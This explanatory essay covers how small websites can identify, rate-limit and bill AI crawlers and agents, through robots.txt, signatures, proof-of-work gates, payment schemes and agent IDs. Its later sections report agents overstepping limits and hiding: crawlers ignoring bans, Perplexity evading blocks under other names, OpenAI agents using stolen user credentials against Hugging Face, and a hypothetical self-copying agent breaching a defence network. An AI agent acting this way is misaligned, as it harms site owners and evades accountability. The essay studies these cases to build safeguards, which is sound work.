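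In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues measured how well crawlers obey robots.txt by putting three increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy university website for two weeks each (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). The table shows how often some well-known crawlers complied.

| Crawler | Promises to obey? | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to the one permitted section | Obeyed a complete ban |
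|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetches pages for users) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers respected the complete ban, while Applebot mostly ignored it despite Apple's promise that it would comply. Some of the violations may have come from impostors, since any program can call itself Applebot. Some crawlers may also have met the 30-second delay by chance, because a crawler that visits rarely will leave that much time between pages anyway.

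TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter, the figure was 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT, according to Digiday. TollBit sells tools for charging bots, so it benefits if people think robots.txt is failing. Its figures also include requests from operators that never promised to obey robots.txt.

OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt from its documentation in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User fetched forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google say robots.txt need not apply when a person has asked for the page, while Anthropic says all its crawlers obey the file.

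The exception is reasonable when someone asks a chatbot about a single page, since an ordinary browser does not check robots.txt either. It is much harder to defend when a person starts an agent once and it then makes 60,000 requests. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites data showing that user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, so the exception now covers a lot of traffic.

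### Checking a signature

A crawler normally identifies itself with a line of text that it can fill in however it likes. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, it would add a digital signature that others cannot forge. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the method, which would work like this for the museum:

1. The travel company creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
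2. Its agent requests the museum's opening hours. The request includes a signature made with the private key, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The museum's server fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. It can save the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the server can log, slow down or block requests signed from that address.

The museum could now enforce its 30-second limit against the travel company without affecting anyone else. But a valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at a particular address. It does not prove who runs the agent or that the agent is harmless, and an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

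Attackers can also steal keys and signatures. Someone who copies a signed request may be able to reuse it until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. A thief with the private key can keep signing requests until the operator withdraws the matching public key and each website updates its saved copy.

The museum must still decide how to handle unsigned requests. It cannot block them, because nearly all its human visitors send them too.

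A signature may also name the wrong company. If the travel company rents its agent from a developer, the museum might see only the developer's signature, and blocking it would shut out all the developer's other customers. Lee and Becker propose in *Your site, your rules* that intermediaries add the name of the agent's operator. The museum would then have to trust the intermediary to give the right name.

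### Making each visit cost computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested requiring a sender's computer to do a small calculation before sending each email. An ordinary sender would hardly notice, but someone sending millions of messages would need a lot of computing power. Websites now use the same idea, called proof of work, against crawlers. One program that does this is Anubis, which is free and which many open-source projects have installed.

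When a browser requests a page, the server first sends a puzzle. A standard formula scrambles a given text together with a number, and the browser has to find a number that makes the result start with, for example, four zeros. It can only do this by guessing. Each digit of the result has 16 possible values, so finding a solution takes an average of 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 guesses. The server can check the answer in one step, and then sends the page and a pass that lets the browser skip the puzzle for a while.

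The cost to a crawler is small. Suppose each puzzle takes one second on a processor that rents for 4 cents an hour, and the travel company's agent has to solve one for every request:

60,000 seconds ÷ 3,600 = 16.7 hours

16.7 hours × $0.04 = $0.67

A 67-cent bill would not make the travel company fix its agent, and the museum would receive none of the money. Such gates work mainly because many simple crawlers cannot run the puzzle's code, an advantage that will shrink as more agents use real browsers. Similarly, Kim and colleagues note that AI can now easily solve CAPTCHAs, the picture and text puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human.

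The museum could set a harder puzzle, but that would burden people more than companies. A visitor with an old phone might wait ten seconds for a page that a data centre could unlock in one. The puzzle would also shut out people who turn off JavaScript for security and many of the crawlers that archive websites, unless the museum made an exception. Signatures could help archives, because the server could recognise their crawlers and let them through without a puzzle.

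### Asking for payment

Cloudflare runs a network that handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, including many small sites. In July 2025 it began a limited test of a payment system, which Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes. A request from a signed crawler goes through these steps:

1. The crawler requests a page from a site that charges.
2. Cloudflare replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and the site's price.
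3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator and pays the site owner.

A crawler can save a step by including its maximum price in its first request. If its operator has no payment account with Cloudflare, the crawler can't get the page, so setting a price blocks most crawlers.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that site owners can use to publish their terms for crawlers. The terms can allow search engines to list a page but require payment when an AI model uses the page in an answer. According to RSL Collective's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025), noncommercial sites can instead ask for a contribution in money or in kind. Crawlers are meant to read the terms before taking a page, but as with robots.txt, they can ignore them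 unless a network such as Cloudflare enforces them.

The RSL Collective also negotiates for its members, much as ASCAP collects royalties for songwriters. An AI company can make one agreement with the collective instead of thousands with separate sites. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that members pay no fee and can still make their own deals.

Large publishers often sign contracts directly with AI companies. The contract sets the price, and the publisher typically gives the company a password or a separate data feed, so the server only has to recognise a customer. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The museum is unlikely to get such a contract, because negotiating one would cost more than the information about its opening hours is worth.

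### What a fair price would be

The university data collected by Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of what an ordinary visit costs. ChatGPT-User made 3,029 visits in 40 days and downloaded 0.98 gigabytes. If bandwidth costs 10 cents a gigabyte:

0.98 GB ÷ 3.029 = 0.32 GB per thousand visits

0.32 GB × $0.10 = $0.032 per thousand visits

A charge of a tenth of a cent per page, or $1 per thousand, would be about 31 times the cost of the bandwidth. On the night of the outage, however, the museum lost $620, including the volunteer's time:

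Loss per thousand requests: $620 ÷ 60 = $10.33

Income at $1 per thousand: $60

The same price that is generous on a normal day would cover less than a tenth of the museum's loss on a bad night. The museum could cover the whole loss by charging a little over one cent per page, but that would overcharge every well-behaved agent. The cost of a request depends on how busy the server is, but pay per crawl started with a single flat price for a whole site. A low price with a rate limit would suit the museum better. The $60 bill might also prompt someone at the travel company to ask why the agent kept opening the same pages.

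Cloudflare has since started moving away from charging per request. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company might crawl a page once and use it in thousands of answers. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced experiments in which AI search companies pay when they use a site's content. This makes sense for a newspaper that wants to sell its articles, but it is worse for the museum, which might receive one small payment for an answer that took 60,000 requests. The new scheme would therefore do little to make AI companies cover the cost of their crawling.

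Another Cloudflare experiment, which would let crawlers check whether a page has changed before requesting it, could help the museum more. Conroy reports that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. If the museum's opening hours were the same as last week, a crawler could skip the request, and no payment would be needed.

Site owners have earned very little so far. Cloudflare's customers were sending over a billion "Payment Required" replies a day by December 2025, but these only request payment. By then, more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL, but a few weeks later iRights.info's *Really Simple Licensing* found AI companies "tight-lipped" about it. In April 2026 John Boyden, who manages partnerships for RSL, said that pay for the vast majority of publishers was "effectively zero". According to Weiss and colleagues,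 even the direct contracts are unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost.

### Finding the person responsible

Developers have more reason to be careful when victims can identify them, and a site owner who wants compensation needs the name of a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tools for this. Identity binding means verifying who a person or company is and linking them to an agent, as a registry links a licence plate to the car's owner. An agent ID is a unique label for one running copy of an agent and can include other information, such as which safety checks the agent has passed.

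Suppose the gym's booking system had required an agent ID. Andrew's agent would have presented its ID when it logged in, and the gym would have recorded it next to the cancelled reservation. If the person who lost the place had complained, the gym could have asked a trusted intermediary who was behind the ID. The intermediary would have revealed Andrew's name only if there was good reason, so he could otherwise have stayed anonymous to the gym.

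Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, which a site could close in an emergency without blocking human users. The site could attract agents to these channels by offering faster access than its ordinary pages do.

These tools are only as reliable as the organisations that do the checking. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Keys are not enough either, because an ordinary key proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its code is unaltered (*Binding Agent ID*, 2025). The paper's solution includes checking the operator's biometric data, which seems excessive for simple tasks such as looking up opening hours.

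### Agents that copy themselves

It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and one of them connects to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

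Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another by its lasting goals. Thin identity is enough for billing. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face needed to identify only OpenAI to know whom to bill.

Speed limits should also apply to operators rather than individual agents. If the museum allowed each agent one request a second, an operator could run eighteen copies and make eighteen requests a second without breaking the rule. Separate IDs for each agent are more useful to the operator, which has to find and stop a copy that misbehaves.

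### The state of the standards

The IETF adopted Web Bot Auth as a working-group draft in 2026, and Meunier and Major published the September version. The draft will lapse in March 2027 unless they renew or replace it. A related IETF proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate. The museum could compare that rate with its own logs.

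The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so they would probably affect the museum only if large companies or government buyers insisted on them.

Much of this technical work concerns agents inside companies. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that standards groups mostly treat an agent as running software, not as a user. Some newer credentials also name the agent's owner, which is the information a victim outside the company needs.

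### Agents that hide

None of these methods works well against an agent that has a reason to hide. *terms.txt* recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare found Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had banned its crawler, by using other names and changing networks. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, so they looked like legitimate users.

OpenAI could have made its network sign every outgoing web request automatically, regardless of what the agents did. Hugging Face might then have found OpenAI's name in its logs on 11 July instead of hearing from the company nine days later. But the agents also attacked from an application on Modal, where OpenAI could not have added its signature.

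Stolen identities could make matters worse, because a site would trust the thief. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) mentions a breach at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that exposed 1.5 million agents' access tokens. A victim who relied on those tokens to identify an agent could have blamed the wrong person.

### Small sites and large networks

A small site that blocks crawlers risks losing visitors. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The risk is greatest with Google, which uses the same crawler for search and AI. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google accounts for 88% of websites' referral visitors. A famous newspaper might persuade Google to pay, but a small museum would only disappear from its search results. Collective bargaining could help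 if enough sites were willing to refuse together.

Cloudflare can refuse access on behalf of many sites at once. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked agents and training crawlers by default for new customers, but only on pages with advertisements. The museum's pages have no advertisements, so the museum would have to change the setting itself.

This also gives Cloudflare considerable power, because it decides which bots count as trustworthy. Lee and Becker call losing that status across a fifth of the web "a deterrent with teeth". A small developer or an archive that Cloudflare classified wrongly could lose access to millions of sites without any court involvement. Cloudflare's customers also include both websites and nearly 80% of leading AI companies. Any server can check a Web Bot Auth signature without Cloudflare's help, but a museum run by volunteers will probably choose a free service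 that already works.

Identifying agents can also compromise the privacy of ordinary people. Someone who uses an agent to research an illness or contact a journalist may not want a record that leads back to them. Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, and Lee and Becker concede that their system may not suit people who would be at risk if they were identifiable. They mention private rate limiting as a possible alternative, which lets a visitor show that it has stayed within a limit without revealing who it is. That could keep the museum's website running, but the museum would not know whom to bill if something still went wrong.
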